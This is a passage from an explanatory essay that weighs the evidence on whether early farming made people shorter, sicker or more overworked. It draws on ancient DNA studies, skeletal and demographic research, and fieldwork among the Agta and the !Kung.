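This explanation doesn't work for the largest fall in height in Europe. *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* (Cox, Ruff and colleagues, 2019) found that people who lived there more than 25,000 years ago were 9.6 cm taller than later foragers and the first farmers. Most of the difference was in leg length, and height fell at about the time another population replaced them. Comparing early farmers with those tall foragers therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of farming.

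Stock and colleagues' regional averages mix locals with migrants. The researchers had too little DNA to tell whether a region's people had changed or different people had moved in.

### How a polygenic score separates genes from environment

A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait, in this case height, from a person's DNA. Researchers first compare the DNA and heights of hundreds of thousands of living people and estimate how much each genetic variant adds or subtracts, typically 1 or 2 mm. They then add up the variants that one person carries:

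score = (copies of variant 1 × its effect) + (copies of variant 2 × its effect) + …

Suppose that the scores predict heights of 170 cm for a forager and 168 cm for a farmer, and that their bones indicate heights of 171 cm and 165 cm. The forager grew 1 cm taller than predicted and the farmer 3 cm shorter. Genes, as measured by the scores, account for 2 cm of the 6 cm difference between them. The other 4 cm may come from diet, disease or anything else that the scores do not capture.

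Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, used this method on 167 prehistoric Europeans whose DNA and intact long bones had both survived. The sample included 23 foragers and 46 people from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. Relative to the heights their scores predicted, the Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The gap in actual height was about 4 cm, so differences in the scores explained almost none of it.

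Marciniak and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for each person's overall genetic ancestry. The gap fell to 2.82 cm, which could arise by chance about 12 times in 100, too often to count as statistically significant. They call this adjustment an overcorrection because it counts part of the genetic effect twice. It may also remove some of the real effect of farming, since in Europe most people with farmer ancestry farmed and most with forager ancestry foraged. But leaving ancestry out is also risky, because the genetic score explained only 8 per cent of the variation in height in this sample and so misses most of the genetic influence on height.

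The foragers in this sample are also an awkward comparison group. Eight of the 23 come from the Upper Palaeolithic (38,000 to 12,000 years ago in this sample), and some may belong to the tall populations that disappeared long before farming. Cox, Ruff and colleagues compared the first farmers with the last foragers separately and found no change in skeletal or genetic height. Their sample was much larger, with 1,159 skeletons and DNA from 1,071 people, but only 12 people were in both sets. They could therefore compare averages, but not check whether particular people had grown as tall as expected from their genes.

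The largest study with bones and DNA from the same people is *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, by Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), a team that included two members of the 2019 study. They compared the thighbones of 659 people from western Eurasia, about four times as many people as Marciniak and colleagues had, which makes their study the best evidence so far on height in Europe. Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and genes explained at least part of the difference. This makes it very unlikely that farming reduced height in Europe by 10 cm, but a smaller decline is still possible. In a commentary, *Human evolution*, Rubio Araúna (2025) goes further and attributes the reduction mainly to changes in ancestry.

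### Why the scores can fail

Polygenic scores are less accurate for people more distantly related to those whose DNA was used to build them. Scores built mainly from modern Europeans can explain more than 30 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry today, but only up to about 10 per cent among ancient people. Ancient DNA is also full of gaps, which researchers may fill with the average for the whole sample.

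Scores can also include effects of environment that researchers have mistaken for effects of genes. Northern Europeans today are taller than southern Europeans, and more of their ancestry comes from herders who moved into Europe from the steppe north of the Black Sea about 5,000 years ago. If northerners were taller only because they ate better, genetic variants common among them would still turn up more often in tall people, and researchers might conclude that these variants make people tall. A score based on those results would then predict that the ancient herders were tall, simply because they were related to modern northerners.

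Brothers and sisters share the same ancestry and usually the same household, so if the sibling with a variant tends to be taller, ancestry cannot be the reason. As a check, Cox, Ruff and colleagues re-estimated the variants' effects from about 17,000 pairs of siblings. They found much the same trends over time, although the smaller sample made the estimates less precise.

But the result of the check can depend on which genetic score is used. In *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature in Early Neolithic Europe*, Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues calculated genetic height scores for western European foragers and several groups of early farmers. The foragers had the lowest genetic height of any group with a standard score, but the highest with a score based on siblings. An earlier study, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, also found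 that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply with farming.

This disagreement affects how much harm can be attributed to farming. If foragers were genetically taller than farmers, genes rather than diet or disease explain part of the fall in height. If foragers were genetically shorter, farmers should have been taller, so comparing skeletons understates the harm.

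Comparing farmers with other farmers avoids the problem. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues did this with the Linearbandkeramik culture, the first farmers of Central Europe. The northern settlements were at the edge of the land that suited their crops. Over half of the people there had enamel defects, compared with about a fifth in the south, and chemical traces in their bones suggest they ate less animal protein. The two groups had similar polygenic scores for height, and the men were about equally tall, but northern women's thighbones were 2 cm shorter than southern women's.

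Enamel defects were about as common in northern men as in northern women, so both seem to have had hard childhoods. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that boys got more help to recover. They did not observe this directly, and some other difference in how people treated boys and girls could have had the same result. Biology alone is a less likely explanation, because poor nutrition usually stunts boys' growth more than girls'. These skeletons are good evidence that early farming was hard on some people, but they also show that the harm depended on where people lived and how their community treated them.

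### Milk and a slow recovery

Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, during childhood. Others keep making lactase, the enzyme that breaks it down, all their lives. This trait, lactase persistence, spread in several populations that kept dairy animals.

Stock and colleagues noticed that height increased mainly in Central and Northern Europe, where crops were unreliable and lactase persistence became common. They propose that fresh milk gave children more energy, and perhaps also a growth factor that breaks down when people make cheese or yoghurt. The dates fit this proposal only loosely, because height in Central Europe began to rise about 8,000 years ago, but the variant for lactase persistence spread between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. The evidence for strong selection comes from the last 3,000 years. The variant therefore probably didn't start the increase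 in height, though it could have added to it later. Stock and colleagues accept that the increase may have come before the genetic change, and that migration could have affected the trend.

Micó Pérez and colleagues tested the variant's effect directly and found that ancient people who carried it were taller by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 1.3 cm if height varied as much as it did in Marciniak and colleagues' sample. That is a large effect for a single variant. The variant has no detectable effect on height today, perhaps because people now have enough other food. This is another reason to distrust scores built from living people when they are applied to ancient people, since such scores would give the variant no weight.

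Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) followed the recovery over a longer period in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress*, measuring 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe that date from the last foragers to the early Middle Ages. Neolithic farmers were shorter and lighter than both the foragers and later farmers. Average body size then recovered gradually over about 6,000 years, most clearly among women in Central Europe.

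The foragers in this study all came from two sites 3 km apart on the Danube, where people lived in fairly permanent villages and ate a lot of fish. They may have been better fed than most foragers, which would make the first farmers look worse. The recovery could also be partly genetic, because steppe herders may have brought variants for tallness. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, Neolithic people were 2.21 cm shorter than later Europeans relative to their genetic scores for height, but only 0.38 cm shorter after adjusting for ancestry. Migration doesn't easily explain why women gained more height than men, though, so living conditions probably improved as well.

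This recovery did not require people to give up farming. Ploughs, dairying and eventually better sanitation helped them while they still farmed. But if the recovery took 6,000 years, it took about 240 generations.

### The osteological paradox

In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued that a village with more lesions on its skeletons could have been healthier than a village with fewer, a problem they called the osteological paradox.

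Suppose an illness strikes 50 of the 100 children in each of two villages. In the first village, 40 of the sick children die within days, before lesions can form on their bones, and 10 survive with lesions. In the second village, where children are better fed, 10 die within days and 40 survive with lesions. Once everyone has died, 10 per cent of the skeletons in the first cemetery have lesions, compared with 40 per cent in the second. An archaeologist who counted lesions would conclude that the second village was less healthy, although 30 more of its children survived the illness.

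*Evolutionary Perspectives on the Developing Skeleton and Implications for Lifelong Health* lists three difficulties behind the paradox.

- **Selective mortality.** The people who die at a given age are not a fair sample of everyone who was alive at that age, because the weakest are the most likely to die.
- **Hidden differences in risk.** Some people are much frailer than others for reasons that leave no mark on the skeleton.
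- **Changing population size.** A growing population has many children, so its cemetery contains many young people even if nobody's chance of dying has risen.

The last difficulty matters especially for early farmers, whose numbers were rising. The paradox also complicates the evidence from height. If farming kept alive small, sickly children who would have died among foragers, the average adult would be shorter even though nobody was worse off.

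According to *We Are the Sons of Our Own Deeds*, Cohen defended the older reading and suggested speaking of "decrepitude" instead of "frailty". Decrepitude is the poor condition of living people, while Wood and colleagues used "frailty" to mean a person's risk of dying compared with others of the same age. Farmers could therefore have been more decrepit without being more likely to die.

Other researchers interpret a lesion by testing whether people who had it died younger than others in their cemetery, as *From Optimism to Opportunity* describes. If they did, the lesion probably indicates frailty rather than the strength to survive. Another method combines many lesions into one index, so that the result depends less on any single one. Both methods need large cemeteries, such as those of Milan and medieval London, where researchers have used them. But Marciniak and colleagues' sample included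 only five foragers with skulls complete enough to check for enamel defects and both kinds of porous lesion.

Even among farmers, the marks do not rise and fall together, so there is no simple way to combine them into a single measure of health. Marciniak and colleagues found porous lesions of the skull vault in 15 of 22 Neolithic people and enamel defects in 7 of 25. In the Bronze Age, after people had become taller again, the pattern was reversed, with porous lesions in 4 of 17 people and enamel defects in 13 of 17. Relative to the heights predicted by their genetic scores, people with at least one of the marks were only about 0.9 cm shorter than people with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

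Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, offer a different way to reconcile the evidence. A body has a limited supply of energy for growth, maintenance, reproduction and defence against disease. They argue that farming increased this supply, but that more infections and births used up the increase and left less for growth. If so, early farmers could have been shorter than foragers despite eating more calories. They might even have lived longer in worse condition, since fighting off an illness saves a life but takes energy from growth. Skeletons alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, but it predicts that farmers faced more infections, which researchers can check without relying on lesions.

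### When diseases from animals appeared

When people die with bacteria or viruses in their blood, some of the microbes' DNA can survive in their teeth and bones. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched for this DNA in the remains of 1,313 people who lived over a period of about 37,000 years. They checked that the fragments showed the chemical damage typical of old DNA, and sorted the microbes by where they usually live and how they spread.

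Diseases people catch from animals first appeared about 6,500 years ago and were most common about 5,000 years ago. Plague had infected 42 people, the earliest of whom lived between 5,700 and 5,300 years ago. Louse-borne relapsing fever, which kills 10 to 40 per cent of those infected, first appeared in a Scandinavian farmer at about the same time. Sikora and colleagues conclude that farming and herding increased the burden of infectious disease.

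But people in the Fertile Crescent had been farming for thousands of years by then, and farmers had reached southern Europe by 7,500 years ago. The peak coincides with the spread of steppe herders, so the rise fits the growth of herding much better than the start of crop farming. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* points to a similarly late date. It reports strong natural selection on immune genes, which may reflect greater exposure to disease in the Bronze Age.

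The delay may partly reflect the limits of the method, which works best for infections that fill the blood with microbes. It usually misses tuberculosis and cannot detect RNA viruses such as influenza and measles. Most of the samples also came from a bone of the inner ear, which preserves microbial DNA less well than teeth do. Livestock carried disease earlier, since *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* describes an 8,000-year-old sheep infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that can also infect people.

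Foragers had serious infections too. Sikora and colleagues found probable diphtheria in a forager who lived in Russia more than 11,000 years ago, and hepatitis B in Siberia almost 10,000 years ago. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* reports plague DNA in 39 per cent of the people tested from four forager cemeteries in Siberia. The disease struck small family groups and seems to have killed many children, especially those aged 8 to 11. Deadly epidemics could therefore occur without farms or crowded villages, although herding probably made infections from animals more frequent.

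### What survives of the claim that farming damaged health

People did not become shorter and sicker everywhere they took up farming. In the Levant and China, where people slowly domesticated local species, average height was mostly stable once they were farming. In Europe, early farmers were probably shorter than the last foragers, but perhaps by no more than 3 or 4 cm, and genes account for some of that difference. Height may have fallen much more in South Asia, but researchers have not yet separated the effects of genes and environment there, as they have begun to do in Europe.

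Two narrower claims have better support. Early farming made life harder for some people, such as women on the northern edge of the Linearbandkeramik. Keeping animals exposed people to more disease, although the evidence for this dates from thousands of years after farming began. Neither claim shows that the average early farmer was less healthy than the average forager, and lesions can't show whether this was so because of the osteological paradox.

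Even a small decline would be enough for Diamond's trap if people failed to notice it in time. A loss of 4 cm in height over 1,000 years is about 1 mm per generation, which no family could have detected. In much of Europe, though, migrants brought farming, so a difference between them and the local foragers is not a decline that either population experienced.

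## Population growth and the spread of farming

Early farmers could have become too numerous to go back to wild food, like the people in the earlier valley example, if they multiplied fast enough. Nobody counted them, so researchers estimate their numbers from the ages of skeletons in cemeteries, radiocarbon dates, and genomes. All of this evidence has serious faults, but most of it suggests that farmers multiplied. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, which changes what it means to say that farming trapped anyone.

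### Young skeletons in cemeteries

The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel looked for signs of growth among the dead. A growing population has a large share of children and teenagers, so a large share of the people it buries are young too. The measure, known as the juvenility index, is

skeletons aged 5 to 19 ÷ all skeletons aged 5 or over

Bocquet-Appel's index leaves out children under 5 because their skeletons are often missing. Farming reached different places thousands of years apart, so he dated each cemetery by how many years before or after farming's local arrival it was used. In Europe and elsewhere, the index rises after farming arrives.

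Bocquet-Appel calls the change behind this rise the Neolithic demographic transition. According to the theory, as summarised in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* (Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović, 2016), starchy cereals and a settled life allowed women to have more children, and the population grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. (Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, perhaps for less time when the mother has energy to spare.) Then new diseases, contamination from human waste, less breastfeeding and a lack of protein in the diet raised deaths, especially among infants, until growth stopped.

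In the Levant, the total fertility rate is estimated to have risen from 4.5 children per woman to 10. At 10 children per woman, about half of them girls, a population growing by 1 per cent a year must have lost roughly three-quarters of its daughters before they could raise families. At 4.5, a stable population would have lost a little over half. So if the estimate is right, farming in the Levant brought many more births and many more child deaths. But the index can't distinguish a rise in births from a rise in child deaths. A disease that killed ten-year-olds would also leave more young skeletons in a cemetery, even if women had no more children than before.

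Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, repeated the cemetery work with more data. They collected data on 212 European cemeteries, of which 101 were usable. The median index was 0.16 for foragers and 0.27 for farmers, a difference that would arise by chance about 6 times in 1,000. The index rose for some 720 years after farming arrived and then levelled off. The difference between foragers and farmers is therefore fairly secure, but the timing is not, because few of the cemeteries date from just before farming, many are small, and people used some of them for centuries.

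The foragers' cemeteries show no population growth before farming, which counts against theories like Cohen's, in which a growing population forced foragers to farm. But this is weak evidence about the origins of farming, because migrants brought farming to most of the regions with these cemeteries.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon dating measures how long ago a plant or animal died. More people leave behind more charcoal, seeds and bones, so a larger population should produce more radiocarbon dates. Each measurement gives a range of possible years, some more likely than others. Researchers add up the ranges for hundreds or thousands of samples and treat the resulting curve as a rough record of population.

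The curve also reflects what archaeologists chose to date. One famous site can supply dozens of dates, so researchers count all the dates from one phase of a site as a single occupation. Less of the older material survives because it has had more time to decay, and changes in atmospheric radiocarbon create peaks and troughs unrelated to population. To allow for both effects, Porčić and colleagues simulated the dates that an unchanging population would have left and looked for places where the real curve differed from the simulation.

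None of this distinguishes a camp of 30 people from a village of 200, so Downey and colleagues used the sizes of recent and ancient settlements to estimate that each farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager settlement. They then combined 8,023 dates from 24 regions of Central and north-western Europe. After farming arrived, the population grew by an average of 0.172 per cent a year for 420 years. It then shrank for about 840 years, falling by a fifth on average and by far more in some regions, such as Britain.

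At that rate, the valley's 1,000 people would have grown to about 2,060 and then fallen to about 1,650. Even after the decline, a return to foraging would have left about four in ten of them without food. This assumes the valley was full when farming began, but the first farmers in a European region were often a small group of migrants with room to spare.

Measured growth is also much slower than in Bocquet-Appel's theory. At 1 per cent a year, a population would grow 65-fold in 420 years, so growth that fast can only have happened in short bursts or in small groups moving onto new land. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* also finds regional rates mostly below 0.5 per cent a year.

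Downey and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the cemetery curve and the radiocarbon curve, and conclude that radiocarbon dates are a valid measure of population. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they smoothed both curves and aligned them at the arrival of farming, and any two smooth curves that rise at the same point will correlate strongly. The agreement supports the population growth but gives much less support to the later decline, because the dip in the cemetery data is small enough to be due to chance.

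### Booms and busts

Population declines matter here because a shrinking population has a chance to return to wild food. In 2013, Stephen Shennan and colleagues reported that the populations of several European regions boomed after farming arrived and then collapsed. They found little correlation between these changes and climate, and concluded that climate was not the main cause. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes the same pattern in most regions, with a decline within a few hundred years of the first boom. More booms and busts followed into the Bronze Age, but the overall trend was upward.

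Not all studies find a bust. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* reports continuous growth without a steep fall in Central Europe and southern Scandinavia, and a decline in south-eastern Europe that came much later than Bocquet-Appel's model implies. It links the main later increase to inventions such as the plough and the wagon. The cause of Europe's booms and busts is also disputed. *Multicentennial cycles* connects them to solar activity and a stable climate, which is unexpected given Shennan and colleagues' result.

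The Central Balkans show how easily the method could mislead. Porčić and colleagues had 72 dates from Serbia, but only 21 after they grouped those from the same phase of a site. The curve rises steeply from about 6200 BC to a peak around 6000 BC, dips, peaks again around 5650 BC and falls sharply after 5500 BC. The dip could be a real fall in population, or it could have appeared because archaeologists were more interested in dating the first farming villages than the ones that came next.

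The evidence for growth is much stronger than the evidence for a general collapse. Downey and colleagues found an average decline of a fifth of the population over 840 years, which would still have left most farming regions with more people than foraging could support.

### Settled and mobile mothers among the Agta

Ancient remains cannot show whether the mothers who had more children also lost more of them, but the Agta of the Philippines offer a present-day comparison. About 1,000 Agta live in Palanan, in north-eastern Luzon, where they spear fish, hunt and gather. They also trade, work for wages and grow a few crops. Some live in camps of temporary shelters and move often, while others have settled in larger camps with permanent buildings.

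Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta. Viral infections and parasitic worms were more common among settled people, and more of their children died. Yet settled women, and women more involved in cultivation, had more children for their age and greater reproductive success overall. *Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) gives total fertility rates of 7.7 for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. Across all Agta, 19 per cent of children die before their first birthday.

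A settled mother could raise more children than a mobile one even if a larger share of hers died. If a third of the children in mobile camps die, a mobile mother with 6.6 children raises 4.4 and loses 2.2. A settled mother with 7.7 children would raise just as many if 43 per cent of hers died, and would lose 3.3. If the death rate among settled children were between a third and 43 per cent, a settled mother would both raise and lose more children than a mobile one.

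Page and colleagues think that early farming spread through this trade-off. If so, it could have spread without improving anyone's life, because families that settled and planted would have grown fastest, however ill they were. This explanation fits Diamond's and Harari's accounts better than the skeletal evidence does.

The Agta can't show how large the effect was in prehistory. The gap between settled and mobile Agta mothers is about one child, while the estimated gap for the Levant is 5.5. Settled and mobile Agta also differ in more than farming. Women with several small children may settle because moving camp is hard, in which case large families would be partly a cause of settling rather than a result.

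### Who became farmers in Europe

Migrants from Anatolia brought farming to most of Europe, whereas in Harari's account foragers drift into farming and their descendants cannot get out. According to *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*, between about 40 and 98 per cent of the ancestry of Neolithic Europeans came from Anatolian farmers. The rest came from local foragers, who must have had children with farmers or taken up farming themselves.

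*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) estimates how often foragers took up farming. The researchers simulated individual people who move around a map of Europe, compete for food, have children and die. Farmers start in Anatolia and spread at about 1 km a year, the speed that archaeologists infer from the oldest farming sites. Foragers who live near farmers have some chance of becoming farmers. The researchers varied this chance and compared the resulting mixtures of ancestry with DNA from 618 Neolithic Europeans.

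The best match had about one farmer in 1,000 converting a forager each year. If foragers had joined the farmers only by having children with them, fewer than 3 per cent of matings could have been between the two groups. Learning by foragers made farming spread only about 0.5 per cent faster.

These estimates are low because even a little learning has a large effect on ancestry. Foragers who became farmers had children who farmed, and those children moved into new land with the other farmers. In a simplified version of the map, if more than 3 farmers in 1,000 had converted a forager each year, Anatolian ancestry would have fallen below half across most of the map. The DNA evidence rules that out for Europe as a whole. Earlier researchers relied on the speed of the expansion, but it is almost useless for estimating how common learning was, because it barely changes until learning becomes very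 common.

The model does not allow farmers to return to foraging, although the ancestry pattern stayed similar when the researchers let the children of mixed couples follow either parent's way of life. It also does not distinguish between foragers who learned to farm out of curiosity and those whom farmers forced to farm.

### Centuries of living side by side

In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) compared the DNA of 67 people who lived between Anatolia and Central Europe with six simulated histories of contact between farmers and foragers. In the best-fitting history, the two groups rarely had children together when farmers first arrived in a place, but did so more often later. The increase lasted about 70 generations, although anything from 2 to 136 would fit. Mixing probably never exceeded 10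 per cent.

The Geneva team also estimated that farmers' effective population size, a genetic measure of how many people were having children, was about five times that of foragers. The estimate suggests that the two groups competed little and drew on about a fifth of the same resources, perhaps because the farmers settled on land that foragers did not use much.

In a University of Geneva press release, Tsoupas says that the transition was "not characterized by violent confrontation or complete replacement". The results support long coexistence, but they do not show that violence was absent, because the simulations do not measure killing separately. Tsoupas and colleagues also mention massacre sites and mass graves from the farming communities of Central Europe around 7,000 years ago.

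The genetic contribution of local foragers also varied by region. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* estimates that they contributed 9 to 20 per cent of the ancestry of Neolithic and Copper Age people in Romania, but 9 to 97 per cent in Poland.

### How quickly foragers disappeared

Ecologists use pairs of equations to describe how predators and prey affect each other's numbers. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, adapted them, with farmers as the predators. In simplified form:

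change in foragers = natural growth − *a* × foragers × farmers

change in farmers = natural growth and immigration + *b* × (*a* × foragers × farmers) − *c* × foragers × farmers

Growth slows as each group approaches its carrying capacity. *a* sets how many foragers are lost through contact with farmers, *b* is the share of those lost foragers who become farmers, and *c* sets how many farmers are lost through contact with foragers. "Lost" covers murder, disease, starvation and moving away.

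The researchers fitted the equations to radiocarbon dates from three regions where migrants had brought farming.

| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 458 | 735 |

These figures are averages over many fits, based on only 69 dates for Iberia, 58 for Kyushu and 102 for Denmark. In more than half of the Danish fits, some foragers remained at the end of the period. The model also could not have shown foragers replacing farmers, because Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues considered only outcomes in which farmers survive in the long run. The table is therefore evidence of how long replacement took where it happened, but not that it had to happen.

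With other parameter values, the same equations allow farmers and foragers to coexist indefinitely, or foragers to outlast farmers. If both groups lose many people through contact, only one survives, and which one depends on their starting populations. Arthur described this kind of path dependence between two technologies.

Farmers could become the majority without driving anyone out. Imagine that 100 farmers arrive among 1,000 foragers whose numbers never change. If the farmers increase by 0.5 per cent a year, they outnumber the foragers after about 460 years, even if no forager dies early or takes up farming. The foragers would disappear altogether only if something else happened, such as if they lost their hunting grounds or married into farming villages. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think that in Kyushu the foragers' decline mattered more at first than the farmers' slow growth.

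### What genomes show about the foragers who remained

Genomes preserve a record of past population size because people in a small population share recent ancestors. If 500 people have children, the chance that two copies of a gene come from the same copy one generation earlier is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if 5,000 people do. Geneticists use the similarity between people's DNA to estimate the effective population size at different times.

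Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx (2024), in *Hunter–gatherer genetics research*, describe a study by Chakraborty and colleagues of 34 Asian forager groups. In 27 of them, the effective population size fell after farming came to the region. The declines were worst on islands and among groups whom farmers had pushed into isolated highlands where crops grow badly.

However, effective population size depends on who marries whom as well as on the number of people. A group that loses contact with its neighbours marries within a smaller circle, so its effective size can fall even if nobody dies. Marriage with outsiders raises the estimate. The choice of groups also matters. A list of surviving forager groups leaves out foragers who took up farming early and prospered, because they now count as farmers.

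Living next to farmers was dangerous for foragers, but it did not always make them decline. In East Africa, the Gumuz took up farming and herding early and kept a large effective population. The Sandawe and the Majangir, who began farming or herding only in the past 500 years, declined sharply over the past 60 generations, as did the Hadza, who were confined to land unsuitable for crops or herds. In Central Africa, by contrast, most forager groups formed lasting economic ties with farmers and kept a fairly stable effective population.

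### Competition instead of a regretted choice

In most of Europe, the foragers and the first farmers were two separate groups, which the usual story of the farming trap treats as one. The foragers mostly kept their way of life until they died out or joined the incoming farmers. Those farmers came from families that had farmed for many generations, so they had no life as foragers to regret leaving.

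Farming still became hard to reverse in these places, but competition between groups locked it in. Farmers had more children and needed less land for each of them, so the share of Europeans who farmed could rise, and foragers could lose the continent, even if hardly any foragers took up farming. This competition need not have involved war. According to the Geneva estimates, the two groups mostly used different resources and lived near each other for a very long time, so the difference in numbers may have mattered more than fighting over the same food.

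A single group's choice matters more where farming began. In Anatolia, local foragers took up farming themselves. Farming also spread within south-west Asia without a large change in ancestry. Archaeologists have taken this to mean that neighbours copied each other, but simulations by LaPolice and colleagues show that migration could produce the same pattern. Across a wide range of learning rates, migrating farmers do most of the spreading, yet ancestry hardly changes because the foragers who join them along the way soon make up most of the population. If farming trapped anyone in the way that Diamond and Harari describe, it was probably these people, who had been foragers themselves or whose parents had been.

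## Work, autonomy and inequality among foragers and farmers

Farming could have made life worse without making people shorter or sicker. Diamond also blames it for inequality and despotism, and many writers believe that farmers had to work harder than foragers. Skeletons provide little evidence about either claim, so most of it comes from anthropologists who have lived with recent foragers and small-scale farmers.

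### The original affluent society

Until the 1960s, most anthropologists thought foragers had to search for food all day to stay alive. At a conference in 1966, the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins disputed this and called foragers the "original affluent society". In *The Original Affluent Society* (1972), he explained that people are affluent if they can easily satisfy their material wants, either by producing a lot or by wanting little. He thought foragers wanted little, partly because they had to carry everything they owned.

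The argument relied mainly on two studies of working time. In 1948, researchers in Arnhem Land in northern Australia found that foragers spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. In 1964, the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded four weeks of work in a camp of about 40 !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. The adults looked for food on about two and a half days a week. Sahlins counted six hours for each of those days, or about 15 hours a week, although other writers usually give Lee's figure as 20.

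The Hadza of Tanzania told the anthropologist James Woodburn that they did not farm because it would be too much hard work. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* quotes a !Kung man's answer when an anthropologist asked why he had not taken up farming as his neighbours had: "Why should we plant when there are so many mongongo nuts in the world?"

### What the short working week left out

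Lee's famous first figure covered only the time people spent away from camp getting food. He later added the time they spent cracking nuts, butchering meat, fetching water and firewood, and making tools. This brought the total to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women, at least twice the first figure. The !Kung probably still worked less overall than people in industrial societies, who by Lee's estimate spend about 40 hours a week cooking, cleaning and shopping on top of their paid work.

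Kaplan collects this and other criticisms in *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”*. The Arnhem Land study is especially weak. One of its two main groups was nine adults with no children to feed. The researchers had picked them up at a mission station and persuaded them to live on wild food for about two weeks. On the fifth day, several of the men, tired of the diet, threatened to leave the study and walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice, but they apparently agreed not to eat it and stayed. Sahlins also had serious reservations about this study, but thought other reports from Australia supported it.

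Free time is also poor evidence of affluence if people are hungry. Lee estimated that the !Kung ate 2,140 kilocalories a day and needed 1,975. But the demographer Nancy Howell, who lived with them for two years, found them very thin and heard them complain of hunger at all times of the year. Lee's four weeks of observation ended on 1 August, just before the leanest months. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"* reanalyses data from the 1960s and concludes that the !Kung's nutrition and health were precarious at best.

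Some of the foragers' leisure was involuntary. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the mongongo crop in one part of the Kalahari, and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people there had stopped looking for food because, they said, there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. They spent their time chatting and mending tools, which would count as leisure and light work in a study of working hours. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, rest in the shade from about ten in the morning until four in the afternoon because they could die of heatstroke if they hunted then.

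Farmers did not necessarily eat more reliably than foragers. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* cites a comparison of 186 societies in which the 36 forager societies had significantly less famine than the others. Foragers can move away from a drought more easily than farmers. Sahlins notes that the farming neighbours of the !Kung and the Hadza turned to wild food when their crops failed. The !Kung could therefore have been hungry much of the time but still less likely to starve than people in a farming village.

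### Ten Agta camps

Comparing the !Kung with farmers elsewhere mixes the effect of farming with differences in climate, customs and how researchers define work. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem by comparing camps of a single people, the Agta of the Philippines. Settled Agta mothers have more children than mobile ones.

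The researchers recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing at four times each day. They sorted the activities into childcare, chores, leisure and work outside the camp, then divided the outside work into foraging and other work, mostly farm labour. The share of outside work that was not foraging ranged from zero to 80 per cent across the camps.

People in the camps that did more farm work had less leisure. According to a University of Cambridge press release, people engaged mainly in farming did about 30 hours of outside work a week, while foragers did about 20. Women accounted for most of the change, and in the camps that farmed most they had half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged. Men's leisure also appeared to fall, by about a third as much as women's, but the apparent fall among men could easily be due to chance.

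Dyble and colleagues are not sure why women lost more. Hunting and spearfishing take years to learn, so men and women may find it easier to share farm work. Men may also have had no more time to give, since they already spent 41 per cent of daylight hours working outside the camp, compared with 17 per cent for women.

This is probably the best evidence that farming takes up more of people's time, but it comes from only ten camps between March and August. The researchers did not assign people to farm work, and camps differed mainly in how close they were to farms and how much their members wanted the work. Few Agta own rice fields, so most who "farmed" were working on other people's land. An Agta family that planted its own field might work more or less.

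Trade also shortens the foragers' working week. The Agta get about a kilogram of rice for a kilogram of fish, and the rice has about three and a half times as many calories. A family that caught 4 kg of fish and traded half of it would end up with about 9,000 kilocalories instead of 4,000, though it would spend some time travelling to trade. Without farmers nearby, the family would have to fish for much longer or find another source of starch. Foragers who lived before farming could not trade in this way, though the first farmers' neighbours may have been able to.

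### Working time in other societies

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) asked a related question about a wider range of people in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, using 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies in Africa, South America and Indonesia. Anthropologists had visited people at random times of day between 1972 and 1987 and noted what they were doing. The records included housework and childcare, which Lee's first count left out.

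The researchers compared people who worked only to supply their own households with people who produced goods for sale or worked for wages. Men in the first group worked about 45 hours a week, and the model predicts about 55 for men whose work is entirely commercial. Women worked nearly 55 hours in either case. The results were much the same when the researchers added data from 14 industrialised countries.

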